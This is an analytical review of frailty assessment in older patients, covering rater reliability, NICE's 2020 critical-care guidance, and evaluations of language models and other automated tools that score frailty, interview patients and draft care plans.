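Suppose a ward has 100 patients, and the first rater puts 20 at level 4 and 20 at level 5. A second rater agrees with the first on 70% of patients at each level and rates the rest one level higher or lower, equally often. Three of the 20 patients at level 4 move up to level 5, and three of the 20 at level 5 move down to level 4. About 30 patients on the ward get a different level, but only these six get a different recommendation. A hospital could therefore ask for a second opinion only for patients at levels 4 and 5, where it would be most useful.

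Patients' own ratings are even less reliable. *Feasibility of preoperative patient self-assessed frailty* compared them with clinicians' ratings for 73 people awaiting surgery. The two ratings matched for 41% of patients and differed by at least two levels for 23%. Where they differed, patients usually rated themselves as frailer than the clinician did. But of the six patients whom clinicians rated as frail, three rated themselves as not frail. Six people are too few for a firm estimate, though the result is a reason not to let an app use a self-rating to rule out frailty.

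### England's critical-care guidance of March 2020

On 20 March 2020, as England's intensive care units risked filling with COVID-19 patients, the country's clinical guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), issued rapid guidance on critical care. It told hospitals to assess adults of all ages for frailty on admission and directed them to the Clinical Frailty Scale. For patients below level 5, the guidance supported critical care if they wanted it. For those at level 5 or above, it told doctors to consider whether critical care was appropriate.

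Disability charities objected at once. A man of 30 with cerebral palsy who needs help with washing and dressing would be at level 6 or 7. An autistic woman of 25 whose parents handle her money and cooking could be at level 5. Both might be as likely as anyone of their age to survive a few weeks on a ventilator. On 25 March, NICE amended the guidance and told clinicians not to use the scale for younger people, or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism. Clinicians were to assess these patients individually instead.

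Its developers had tested the scale on older Canadians. When a woman of 85 starts to need help with dressing, the usual reason is that several body systems have declined together, so her dependence is a sign of lost reserve. A man with cerebral palsy may have needed the same help all his life, and his dependence is little evidence of the state of his heart or lungs. If two nurses agreed that he was at level 7, the score would be reliable and would correctly describe the help he needs, but it would not be a valid measure of his chance of surviving intensive care. Better training for raters could not have solved this, so NICE had to change the rule. It could do so within five days partly because the rule was public and plainly written, and the people it affected could see what was wrong with it.

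Even when restricted to people over 65, the scale is not equally informative for everyone. *Prognostic value of frailty across age groups in emergency department patients* (2025) found that it predicted outcomes best in the youngest of the older patients and less well in the oldest. In *Validation of the Clinical Frailty Scale for predicting 90-day mortality*, which followed 4,639 patients aged 75 and over in three Australian hospitals, its c-statistic for death within 90 days was only 0.62. All of them had already screened positive for being near the end of life, and any score separates such similar patients less well. But a hospital short of beds would also be choosing among similarly ill patients.

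Studies of frailty and COVID-19 can also be hard to interpret. *Association of Frailty with Adverse Outcomes in Patients with Suspected COVID-19 Infection* counted either death or admission to intensive care within 30 days as an adverse outcome. If doctors use frailty to decide who enters intensive care, frailer patients are less likely to be admitted there and perhaps more likely to die. The rate of the combined outcome then partly reflects the hospital's admission policy.

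### Language models as raters

Automatic scoring is attractive partly because staff often have no time to rate patients themselves. In *Is the clinical frailty scale feasible to use*, Hörlin, Munir Ehrlington and colleagues (2023) examined 4,235 visits to three Swedish emergency departments that had recently introduced the scale, and found ratings for only 47% of visits.

An early test of a language model came from Singapore General Hospital. In *Use of a large language model with instruction-tuning*, Kee, Sng and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 seven written patient scenarios that people had already rated. They tried a basic prompt and a fuller one, which included the scale's definitions, told the model to be accurate, and controlled its temperature, a setting for how random its word choices are. With the fuller prompt, kappa across repeated ratings was 0.887. The model's median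 ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

The kappa of 0.887 measures the model's consistency across repeated ratings, not its accuracy. A model that rated every patient one level too high would be perfectly consistent. On the ward of 100 patients, it would move all 20 people at level 4 across the cut-off on every run. Repeating the rating catches human errors more easily, because a second rater often makes different ones. The Singapore study's evidence on accuracy is that the model's ratings differed from the human ratings by up to one level, which is enough to change the recommendation for anyone at level 4 or 5.

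The two prompt wordings also produced significantly different ratings in five of the seven scenarios, so a hospital that rewrites its prompt may change its patients' frailty ratings even though their health hasn't changed. Changing the model could have the same effect, because two models can each be perfectly consistent and still rate the same patient differently. Records should therefore include the model and prompt used for each rating.

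GPT-3.5 had the most difficulty with scenarios that gave little information about everyday activities, and Kee and colleagues think it may have rated these patients as too frail. They suggest that human raters fill such gaps with assumptions, for instance that patients can wash themselves if their notes don't mention washing. Neither approach is safe, and which does more harm depends on whether a high rating leads to a referral or a refusal of treatment. It would be better to report that the notes are insufficient for a rating and include the question that someone should ask the patient.

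GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and seven tidy scenarios are much easier to read than a real record. The more recent evidence from real records mostly concerns related scores. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 models on the Charlson index, a weighted count of diseases, using the diagnosis lists of 200 orthopaedic patients. Human raters agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97, but the models matched the human consensus for only 34% to 79% of patients. They did worst with the sickest patients, for whom the best model was right 56% of the time. Between 22% and 32% of the discrepancies arose because the diagnosis lists were too incomplete for any classification, so a better model would not have helped with those.

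The Clinical Frailty Scale is probably harder to score from a diagnosis list than the Charlson index is. The list contains most of what the Charlson index needs, but it seldom shows whether someone can cook or get dressed. Therapists' and nurses' notes are more useful for this, but a model that reads notes from a hospital stay without allowing for the acute illness would rate the woman with pneumonia at level 7.

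The Swedish student's 70% is a fairer benchmark for a language model than perfect agreement, because the student also had only the records. For a proper comparison, researchers would give the model and several human raters the same notes and check both sets of scores against a separate interview. Besides kappa, they would need to report how many patients were scored on the wrong side of the cut-off, and in which direction.

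### When the answer is already in the question

A model can also appear accurate because its inputs overlap with the rating it predicts. Yıldız, Duman and Tüfekçi (2026), in *Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment Domains and Routine Inflammatory Indices*, measured how large this effect can be. They studied 284 patients at a Turkish hospital clinic, with a median age of 84, and used statistical models to predict which of them clinicians had rated at level 5 or above. The patients had their geriatric assessment and frailty rating on the same day.

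| Information in the model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, body mass index, number of diseases, polypharmacy | 0.611 |
| The same, plus tests of everyday function, cognition, nutrition, mobility and mood | 0.866 |
| Without the function and cognition tests | 0.779 |
| Also without the nutrition and mobility tests | 0.657 |

The full model predicts the rating well partly because clinicians use everyday function and cognition directly when they choose a level. For example, a test of whether someone can dress alone predicts a rating that already depends on that ability. Yıldız and colleagues therefore describe the full model's accuracy as a measure of how closely the assessment reproduces the rating.

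Not all of the fall from 0.866 to 0.657 is due to circularity. Poor nutrition and slow walking are part of what makes people frail, so removing them from the model removes real information as well as overlap, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Age and the number of diseases hardly distinguished frail from non-frail patients in this very old group (0.611), whereas the Catalan version of the eFI, which relies heavily on diagnoses, did much better against the same scale in a different population.

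A model that reproduces clinicians' ratings can still be useful, for example to fill in a level when staff have assessed a patient but not rated them. It will also reproduce the clinicians' mistakes, and these will not show up in its accuracy figure. If the clinicians had rated everyone with cerebral palsy as severely frail, a model that did the same would score well. The problem is more direct with language models, because a note may already contain the phrase "moderately frail" or the level itself. The Swedish study avoided this by hiding the interview rating from the student. Testing a model against a later event, such as a fall or a move into a care home, also avoids this problem, but it does not establish whether the level is right.

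### Frailty and the new Alzheimer's drugs

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Patients receive them by regular infusion and need repeated MRI scans because the drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. In *Integrating frailty into decision-making for disease-modifying therapies in Alzheimer’s disease*, Bellelli, Brignoli and colleagues (2026), a panel of European specialists and family doctors, set out how frailty might affect the decision to treat.

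One reason for caution is that, in a study cited by Bellelli and colleagues, frail hospital patients had about twice the risk of adverse reactions to medicines in general. Frail people may also cope less well with brain swelling, and they are more prone to delirium, which accelerates cognitive decline. They may benefit less from clearing amyloid, because their memory loss often has several causes and amyloid is only one of them. Travel, scans and infusions are also a heavier burden for someone who already struggles to leave the house.

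The case against exclusion is that nobody has shown these drugs to work less well, or do more harm, in frail people. The main trials did not assess frailty systematically, so the number of frail participants is unknown. About 32% of people with Alzheimer's disease who live at home are frail, so a rule against treating them would exclude a large group based on a plausible guess. That guess could be wrong, since in some trials of heart treatments frailer patients benefited as much as others, or more in absolute terms. Frailty can also lessen or go away, as it had for 20% of people in one cohort at three years, so a refusal based on a single assessment may stay in place after the person's frailty has improved.

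The panel concludes that there is not enough evidence to systematically include or exclude frail people, but its proposed pathway has a cut-off at the first step. Family doctors would direct people with severe frailty to community services for assessment and support instead of to a specialist clinic that could offer the drugs. Severe frailty means an eFI of at least 0.36, a score of at least 0.21 on an Italian equivalent, or all five signs of the frailty phenotype, each combined with clinical judgement. People with milder frailty would go on to the clinic, where a team could treat them, work on exercise and nutrition first, or do both at once.

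The panel supports the cut-off because severely frail people have a much higher risk of death and little reserve, so they are unlikely to benefit much. That is reasonable for someone who may not live long enough to gain from slower decline. But the panel is inferring likely benefit from risk of death, and the eFI is a weak basis for that inference in a single patient. The panel also gives one eFI cut-off without saying which version of the eFI it applies to. A patient with an eFI2 of 0.30 is severely frail by that version's categories but would pass a cut-off of 0.36.

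The panel recommends the Clinical Frailty Scale for bedside use but not for this cut-off. The drugs are for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and mild dementia corresponds to level 5 on the scale. A program that excluded everyone at level 5 or above would reject most people with mild dementia because they had the disease that the drug treats. Bellelli and colleagues ask researchers to separate general vulnerability from the loss of function that Alzheimer's disease causes.

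Several members of the panel have financial ties to drug companies. Bellelli, for example, reports consulting and lecture fees from Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab. Such ties could bias the panel towards wider treatment, but its argument that frail people are missing from the evidence doesn't depend on them. The panel also proposes getting some of that evidence from completed trials. Researchers could use the existing data to calculate a frailty index for each participant, pool the results, and check whether the drugs' benefits and harms changed as frailty increased. They have already built such indices from drug trials in other diseases, but for Alzheimer's drugs they would first need access to each participant's original records.

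## GRACE: an AI interview in place of a clinician's assessment

Cancer doctors also have to decide whether a frail patient should have a demanding treatment, but unlike the Alzheimer's panel, they can draw on randomised trials. In two large American trials, fewer older patients had severe side effects when the results of a geriatric assessment were turned into specific recommendations. Many clinics lack the staff for these assessments, so researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have tested GRACE (Geriatric Risk and Capability Evaluation), a conversational AI system that interviews the patient and reports problems in the areas a clinician would assess.

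### From a finding to a change in treatment

The American Cancer Society's *How Geriatric Assessments Can Benefit Older Adults with Cancer* notes that two 75-year-olds with similar cancers can tolerate treatment very differently. Standard treatments come from trials that enrolled few people over 70 with disabilities or several diseases, so the usual dose may be too much for them. Severe side effects can also make older people lose their independence. An oncologist quoted by the National Cancer Institute warns against treatment that greatly improves the cancer but leaves the patient unable to live alone. The *Geriatric Assessment ASCO Global Guideline*, from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), recommends an assessment for everyone over 65 with cancer and, for those having drug treatment, a care plan that addresses any deficits found.

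The GAP70+ trial set out which findings should lead to which actions. Its *Supplementary appendix* (Mohile, Mohamed and Xu, 2021) lists the tests, the cut-offs and how often oncologists chose each action for patients with an impairment. The table gives examples.

| Domain | A result that counts as impaired | Actions chosen (share of impaired patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical performance | Timed Up and Go over 13.5 seconds | Exercise advice (83%), changed dose (47%), physiotherapist (24%) |
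| Function | Needs help with any one everyday task | Exercise advice (85%), changed dose (49%), physiotherapist (27%) |
| Cognition | Recalls none of the words in a short memory test | Written instructions (74%), fewer high-risk medicines (64%) |
| Nutrition | Lost more than 10% of body weight in six months | Stronger anti-sickness treatment (73%), dietitian (44%) |
| Polypharmacy | Five regular prescription medicines | Bring all medicines to the next visit for review (55%) |
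| Psychological | 5 or more on a 15-point depression scale | Social worker (39%), counselling (19%) |

The cut-offs were fixed rules, and practice staff used a web-based program to produce each patient's summary and recommendations. The oncologist then chose from these recommendations. A typical dose change was to start 20% lower and increase the dose if the patient coped well.

### What the two trials tested

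*Evaluation of geriatric assessment and management on the toxic effects of cancer* (Mohile, Mohamed and colleagues, 2021) reports GAP70+, a trial that randomised 40 clusters of community cancer practices. It enrolled 718 patients aged 70 and over who had incurable cancer and at least one impairment, and who were starting a treatment with a high risk of severe side effects. Every patient had the assessment, but only oncologists in the intervention group received the summary and recommendations. The other oncologists received an alert if a patient did very badly on the depression or memory tests.

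Within three months, 51% of patients in the intervention group had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, compared with 71% under usual care, or about one fewer patient for every five treated. Falls were also less common, at 12% compared with 21%. These differences arose partly because oncologists started more intervention patients on a reduced dose or combination (49%, compared with 35% under usual care).

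The two groups differed somewhat at the start. For example, 18% of the intervention group had lung cancer, compared with 31% of the usual-care group. But the result favoured the intervention in every subgroup the researchers checked. A more serious worry is that gentler treatment might shorten lives. Survival over a year was similar, with a hazard ratio of 1.05, but the confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 1.29, so the trial does not rule out a modest increase in deaths.

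The GAIN trial randomised individual patients at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, and analysed 605 people aged 65 and over who were starting chemotherapy. In the intervention group, a team that included a nurse practitioner, a pharmacist and a physiotherapist reviewed each assessment and acted on results beyond set thresholds. In the comparison group, the oncologist received the assessment results without the team's advice. Severe side effects occurred in 50.5% of the intervention group and 60.6% of the comparison group. The groups had similar starting doses and survival, so the benefit probably came from the supportive care. Emergency visits and hospital admissions did not differ significantly between the groups.

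A small Indian study of the same approach, *Effectiveness of a Geriatric Assessment-Driven Intervention (GAIN) on Chemotherapy Toxicities*, found severe side effects in 17 of 35 patients who received the intervention and 26 of 35 who did not.

Both large trials assessed every patient, so they tested what happens after the assessment. In GAIN, the assessments pointed to about ten possible measures per patient in each group. The team carried out 77% of them, while oncologists who received only the results carried out 12.5%. *Geriatric Assessment in Oncology* describes early pilot trials in which sending doctors a summary, with no structured follow-up, did not reduce side effects. Even a perfectly accurate interview by GRACE might therefore achieve little if the oncologist received only its report.

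### What GRACE found and missed

In *GRACE*, an abstract for ASCO's 2026 annual meeting, Naeim, Cheng and colleagues compared the system with a manual assessment in 70 people aged 65 and over. They recruited participants through UCLA's patient portal and at active senior living centres. The abstract does not specify how many participants had cancer or which model was used for the conversation. Naeim reports a leadership role at a company called Invista Health, and two co-authors report leadership roles and stock in a company called Vertex. The disclosures do not show whether either company has an interest in GRACE.

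The abstract's text and table give slightly different overall results. The text gives a sensitivity of 0.73, a specificity of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.63, and *The 2026 ASCO Annual Meeting Geriatric Oncology Update* (Zhi, 2026) repeats those figures. The table gives 0.72, 0.96 and 0.65. The figures below come from the table, which also breaks the results down by domain. The counts are calculated from the table's rates and confidence intervals, which are consistent with 55 answers per person, or 3,850 in all. AC1 is a second measure of agreement.

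| Domain | Problems on manual assessment | Also found by GRACE | Sensitivity | Reported by GRACE only | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General health | 47 | 41 | 0.87 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Physical | 71 | 61 | 0.86 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Function | 16 | 9 | 0.56 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Social support | 97 | 61 | 0.63 | 59 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Psychological | 79 | 45 | 0.57 | 44 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
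| Other diseases | 39 | 25 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Polypharmacy | 38 | 37 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All | 387 | 279 | 0.72 | 151 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

GRACE did best on polypharmacy, where each person had one answer that depended on a countable fact. It did much worse on functional and psychological problems, where people have to judge how well they are coping. The functional result is very uncertain because there were only 16 problems to find, giving a confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.77. The evidence that GRACE misses many psychological problems is firmer, with 79 problems to find and an interval of 0.46 to 0.67.

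Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the manual assessment. A man might tell GRACE that he feels hopeless and then tell a nurse that he is fine, and GRACE's correct report would then count as a false alarm. The researchers would need a second manual assessment of the same people to find out how often this happens.

Another possible remedy is to ask a relative as well. A daughter who does her father's shopping, for example, may be a better source on his functional problems than he is. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes a language-model system designed to interview both patients and people who know them. In 30 adults with suspected dementia, the system showed promising agreement with specialists who did not know its results.

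### Why agreement is both 0.92 and 0.65

AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, allows for chance agreement as kappa does but estimates it differently. The whole difference between 0.92 and 0.65 comes from that estimate. These are the 3,850 answers:

| | Problem on manual assessment | No problem on manual assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE reports a problem | 279 | 151 | 430 |
| GRACE reports no problem | 108 | 3,312 | 3,420 |
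| Total | 387 | 3,463 | 3,850 |

The two assessments match on 3,591 answers, or 93.3%. Because both say "no problem" about nine times out of ten, kappa puts the agreement expected by chance at 81.0%:

Kappa = (0.933 − 0.810) ÷ (1 − 0.810) = about 0.65

AC1 starts from the average share of answers that report a problem, here 10.6%. Its estimate of chance agreement is twice that share multiplied by the remainder, or 2 × 0.106 × 0.894 = 0.190:

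AC1 = (0.933 − 0.190) ÷ (1 − 0.190) = about 0.92

Kappa and AC1 differ more as problems become rarer, because kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1 while AC1's falls towards 0. Both are 0.97 for polypharmacy, which 38 of the 70 people had.

There is a reasonable case for AC1. When a condition is rare, kappa can be low even though two raters almost always agree. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this the kappa paradox. The same review warns against applying kappa's verbal labels, such as "substantial", to AC1. Doing so can easily mislead. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which counts as "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would count as "substantial". Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's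 AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, conclude that the two statistics respond quite differently to how common a condition is.

AC1 has a serious weakness as a measure of software meant to find problems, because it can be high even when the software finds none. A program that skipped the interview and answered "no problem" to all 3,850 questions would match the manual assessment 89.9% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.89, close to GRACE's 0.92, although its kappa would be 0. On the functional questions alone, its AC1 would be 0.97, the same as GRACE's to two decimal places. A clinic choosing a system should therefore look at sensitivity in each domain before AC1 or kappa.

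### A hundred people with a functional problem

Suppose 100 people about to start chemotherapy each have one functional problem, such as needing help with shopping, and software makes referrals from GRACE's report without anyone checking it. With a sensitivity of 0.56, GRACE would find 56 of the problems and miss 44. Given the confidence interval, it could miss between 23 and 67.

Those 44 people would get no referral for the problem, though some would not have had one even if it had been found. If their oncologists had known about the problem and acted as the oncologists in GAP70+ did, about 37 of the 44 would have received exercise advice, 22 a changed dose and 12 a referral to a physiotherapist. The changed dose may matter most, because someone who starts on the full dose can become seriously ill before anybody notices they were struggling at home.

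People with several functional problems are more likely to be found, since reporting one problem is enough to be counted as impaired. If GRACE's misses were independent, it would miss all three problems in the same person about 9% of the time (0.44³). The true figure is probably higher, because someone who says he manages well with shopping is likely to say the same about cooking and cleaning. Some people whose functional problems were missed would still get help, because GAP70+ recommended almost the same actions for poor physical performance, where GRACE's sensitivity was 0.86.

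False alarms can also do harm. The manual assessment did not confirm 8 of the 17 functional problems that GRACE reported. An unnecessary exercise leaflet is harmless, but an unnecessary dose reduction could weaken the treatment of someone fit enough for the full dose. The proportion of false alarms should be lower in a cancer clinic, because functional problems are more common there. In GAP70+, 57% of patients had at least one.

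### The case for using it before a visit

GRACE's developers interviewed 15 clinicians, who saw it as a way to collect information before an appointment. The developers do not propose that it act alone, and Zhi describes it as automating parts of the assessment rather than replacing clinicians. Participants liked it, and 84% reported confidence in using it.

The strongest argument for GRACE is that many older patients with cancer currently get no geriatric assessment. Finding 56 out of 100 functional problems is a large improvement on that, as long as a report of "no problem" does not stop the oncologist from asking, and nobody has yet tested whether it does.

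One alternative to GRACE is a programme Zhi describes, in which trained oncology nurses did the assessments and referred only complex cases to a geriatrician. Even then, only 204 of 431 eligible patients took part. Zhi also reports a Brazilian trial of remote assessment in which 63% of patients had limited digital literacy, which could also be a barrier to using GRACE. Many of GRACE's testers presumably used an online patient portal, so they may have found it easier to use than most patients would.

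A nurse who reviewed only the problems GRACE reported could remove false alarms but would find none of the 108 it missed. Follow-up leaves the same gap in the eFI and ICOPE. The nurse would do better to accept GRACE's answer on the number of medicines and ask everyone again about function, mood and social support. Those three domains account for 25 of the 55 answers and 77 of the 108 missed problems. The nurse would still skip more than half of the questions, although some of the remaining ones take longer to ask well than to read out.

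### Robots and gait video

An interview cannot measure how fast someone walks, yet physical performance was the most common impairment in GAP70+, affecting 93% of patients. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots*, used a robot and a depth camera to automate two physical tests, the Timed Up and Go and the Short Physical Performance Battery, at a rehabilitation centre in Barcelona. The robot guided 81 older adults through the tests, following a programmed decision structure rather than using a language model.

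Most of the robot's timings agreed very closely with the reference measurements (intraclass correlations above 0.9). Its overall scores on the battery agreed less closely with the therapist's (kappa 0.67). The battery turns times into points at fixed cut-offs, so a difference of a fraction of a second can change the score. An occupational therapist supervised every session for safety, so the sessions did not show that the robot can free staff for other work.

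Attempts to recognise frailty from video of a person walking are less advanced. McDaniel, Roemmich and colleagues (2026), in *Silhouette-Based Gaitomics for Frailty Assessment in Older Adults*, reduced recordings of 66 people to moving silhouettes and used statistical models to classify the participants as frail, pre-frail or non-frail. The best area under the curve was 0.65 for all three groups and 0.83 for frail against non-frail people. It was 0.55 for pre-frail against non-frail people, barely better than chance. Women made up 15 of the 17 frail participants but 11 of the 25 non-frail ones, so the models may partly have learnt to tell women's silhouettes from men's.

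Deep-learning models did better in *The Gait Signature of Frailty* (McDaniel, Pal and colleagues, 2026), where one reached an area under the curve of 0.78 and a weighted kappa of 0.62, but pre-frail people were again the hardest to identify. A quick video check would be most useful for this group, since a doctor can often see that a very frail patient walks badly. Neither result transfers easily to cancer care. The silhouette study included only people who could walk for five minutes without stopping, and it excluded anyone with active cancer.

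## Language models writing care plans from assessment results

GRACE reports problems and leaves the plan to a clinician. A language model can also write the plan, using the assessment and any other records the service holds about the person. This is harder than filling in a score because the records often conflict and the model must choose which to use.

### Eleven plans from interRAI results

In *Can AI write my care plans?*, Oras, Puis and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write care plans for 11 patients whom care managers had chosen from their own practice. The model received the interRAI results, hospital discharge summaries, national health records and prescription data that the managers themselves work from. The managers then judged the plans.

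The reviewers rated nine of the 11 plans as clinically safe or minimally risky, and found the listed diagnoses relevant or mostly relevant in eight. Four reviewers said the plan added something useful, such as a mention of sleep apnoea or an allergy, or a more structured follow-up. Five thought it added little, and two reported incorrect or confusing details. Most liked the clear layout.

Eleven plans are too few to establish how often such plans are safe. The managers picked the patients themselves, and even with a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for nine out of 11 would run from 48% to 98%. The team also produced the plans iteratively, so a first draft in a busy service could be worse. Nobody rated human-written plans on the same questions, and a care manager's plan might also contain an outdated diagnosis.

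The choice of reviewers was a strength. One plan included a diagnosis that belonged to the patient's spouse, and a reviewer who had never met the couple would probably have missed the error.

### Bad input or bad reasoning

A care plan may contain a wrong statement because the model correctly copied a wrong record or because it misread a correct one. In the first case somebody has to fix the record, while in the second a better model might help. Oras and colleagues list the faults without tracing them to the records, so the table groups the faults by the information the model was given, and some of the entries are educated guesses.

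| Reported fault | Likely source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses no longer active | Probably bad input | Records often keep a diagnosis after the illness has ended |
| A spouse's diagnosis | Unclear | Someone may have filed it in the wrong record, or the model may have misread a note about the spouse |
| Stopped treatments still listed | Unclear | The prescription data may have been out of date, or the model may have overlooked a later discharge summary |
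| Active medicines missing | Probably bad reasoning | The model had the prescription data, though these would not show medicines bought over the counter |
| Unclear dose of metoprolol, a heart medicine | Unclear | Two records may have given different doses |
| Duplicate blood-pressure treatment | Unclear | A doctor may have prescribed both medicines, or the model may have listed one medicine under two names |
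| Incorrect combinations of medicines | Unclear | The patient may really have been taking them, or the model may have put them together |
| Text too general, or "detached from the patient's story" | Probably bad reasoning | An interRAI assessment contains plenty of detail about daily life |

Five of the eight faults remain unclear, but the team could settle most of them by checking each wrong statement against the original records. The most common complaint, made by almost all the reviewers, was that the plans missed recent changes, such as a treatment that had been stopped. If a medicine was on the prescription list but marked to be stopped in the discharge summary, the model had enough information to detect the conflict and flag it for checking, even though one source was wrong. In two cases, reviewers thought the medication errors could put the patient at risk if nobody corrected them.

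None of the reported faults concerns the interRAI answers, which may all have been right. The pilot did not change or remove any of these answers, so it cannot show what ChatGPT-5 would have written from an inaccurate or incomplete assessment.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By July 2026, *Large Language Models in Post-Acute and Long-Term Care*, a letter in a journal for long-term care doctors, had named GPT-5.5 among the leading models, and stronger ones have come out since. The letter also lists inputs on the scale of a million words among the features of such models, which would let a service include more of a patient's records. However, more records would not by themselves enable the model to identify which entry is out of date.

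### Tests on complete written cases

Models look better when researchers write the cases. *Evaluating the Clinical Decision-Making Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Common Geriatric Syndromes* (Cassar, Galea and Ferry, 2026) tested the free version of GPT-5 on seven short scenarios, each about one problem such as falls, delirium or frailty. The researchers told the model to follow British guidelines. Five consultant geriatricians scored each answer from 0 to 2 on five qualities, so the maximum total for each quality across the seven scenarios was 70.

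GPT-5 scored 66 for clarity, 63 for safety, 61 for following guidelines, 59 for accuracy and 55 for completeness, which is 87% of all available points. But its mistakes were specific, and some were relevant to safety. For a woman of 84 who was dizzy and occasionally confused, the model named her sleeping pill as a possible cause of confusion but wrongly included paracetamol too, and it did not suggest checking whether her blood pressure dropped when she stood up. For a man who had fallen twice, it advised a lower dose of a prostate medicine that comes in only one dose.

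The frailty scenario describes Mrs Wright, who is 88. She has lost 5 kg in six months, walks slowly, has a weak grip, tires easily and needs help with bathing. The first four are among the five signs of the frailty phenotype. GPT-5 mentioned only the phenotype as a way to assess her, and the geriatricians marked its answer down for leaving out the Clinical Frailty Scale, the electronic frailty index, the Timed Up and Go test and a falls assessment. The answer scored 41 out of 50, the second lowest of the seven.

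In a real clinic, perhaps nobody would have measured Mrs Wright's grip, and her notes might record her weight from two years ago. The scenario's writer invented every fact and included only those that mattered, so it doesn't test whether a model can detect missing or doubtful information. A model that would flag a missing grip test and one that would treat the result as normal could give identical answers about Mrs Wright and get the same score. A researcher could tell them apart by deleting the sentence about her grip, or by changing "weak" to "normal" while leaving in the signs that make a normal grip surprising.

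General questions that don't concern a particular patient are even easier to answer. Martini (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, put 50 common questions from older patients to ChatGPT 5.1 in November 2025, and ten geriatricians rated the answers. The median scores out of 5 were 4.32 for accuracy and 1.59 for potential harm. The model received no information about the user except that they were over 70 and had several health problems. A good general explanation of osteoporosis can earn a high rating in this kind of test, but a care plan also has to be correct for the individual patient.

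### Removing facts from the input

*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real conversations between users and chatbots, observes that patients often leave out important facts because they do not know which ones matter. In one recurring pattern, someone asks how to lower a laboratory value and mentions only later that a doctor has called it genetic. Researchers can imitate this by removing facts. When *MedClarify* (2026) hid one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms, examination findings or past illnesses, from Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024, the model's diagnoses became less accurate. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when information is missing, so it matters more whether the model detects the gap.

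In July 2026, Afrasyab tested how language models respond to missing information by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, 2026). An answer passed if it asked for the missing information, warned about it or expressed suitable uncertainty, and failed if it gave confident advice as though nothing were missing. Other language models graded the answers.

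| Model | Confident answers, marked by GPT-5.5 | Confident answers, marked by three other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it marked its own answers and third when the other models marked them. Two independent clinicians then judged 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. One failed 48% of them and the other 30%, compared with 16% to 34% for the four AI markers. A service that tests its care-planning software with another language model may therefore get a result that is too favourable.

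The test has flaws. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 24 broke off mid-word, an obvious clue that something was missing. A blank item in an assessment usually gives no such clue; a zero in the eFI, for example, may mean "healthy" or "never checked". Fourteen of the messages Afrasyab checked could still be answered. The pass mark also combined asking with warning, so the results don't show how often each model asked.

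In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 invented medical cases in October 2026. They gave the models 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence for each case. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician, and Yang and Wu counted asking separately from the other two. Nothing in the prompt indicated whether more evidence existed.

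Qwen 3.8 27B responded with a question in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence and in 50% when it had all of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, whether it had three-quarters of the evidence or all of it. GPT 5.6 Terra handed over more cases than Gemini did. With identical evidence, at least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 tests, so whether a missing fact prompts a question depends heavily on which model a service uses.

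Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen asks useful questions by comparing the facts it requested with facts picked at random from the same case. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a fact it had requested and 57% of the time after a random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The requested facts did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses.

### Knowing when a missing answer matters

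Some blanks do not need a question at all. With 8 blanks in a 40-item frailty index and a cut-off of 0.20, a woman with 10 known deficits counts as frail whatever the missing answers are, because her index is at least 0.25. With only 6 known deficits, her index could fall on either side of the cut-off. For a score on which more points mean a worse result, the missing answers cannot change the classification if

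lowest possible score ≥ cut-off, or highest possible score < cut-off

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise when an incomplete assessment contains enough information to settle a patient's classification. The researchers wrote pairs of cases for 15 clinical scores, including CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Both cases in a pair had missing items, but only one could be classified, and the model had to pick it. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The researchers then added one more relevant fact to either case, chosen so that the correct answer stayed the same.

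| Model | Errors at the start | Fact added to the settled case | Fact added to the unsettled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 34.2% | 23.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5, maximum reasoning | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 42.5% | 35.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |

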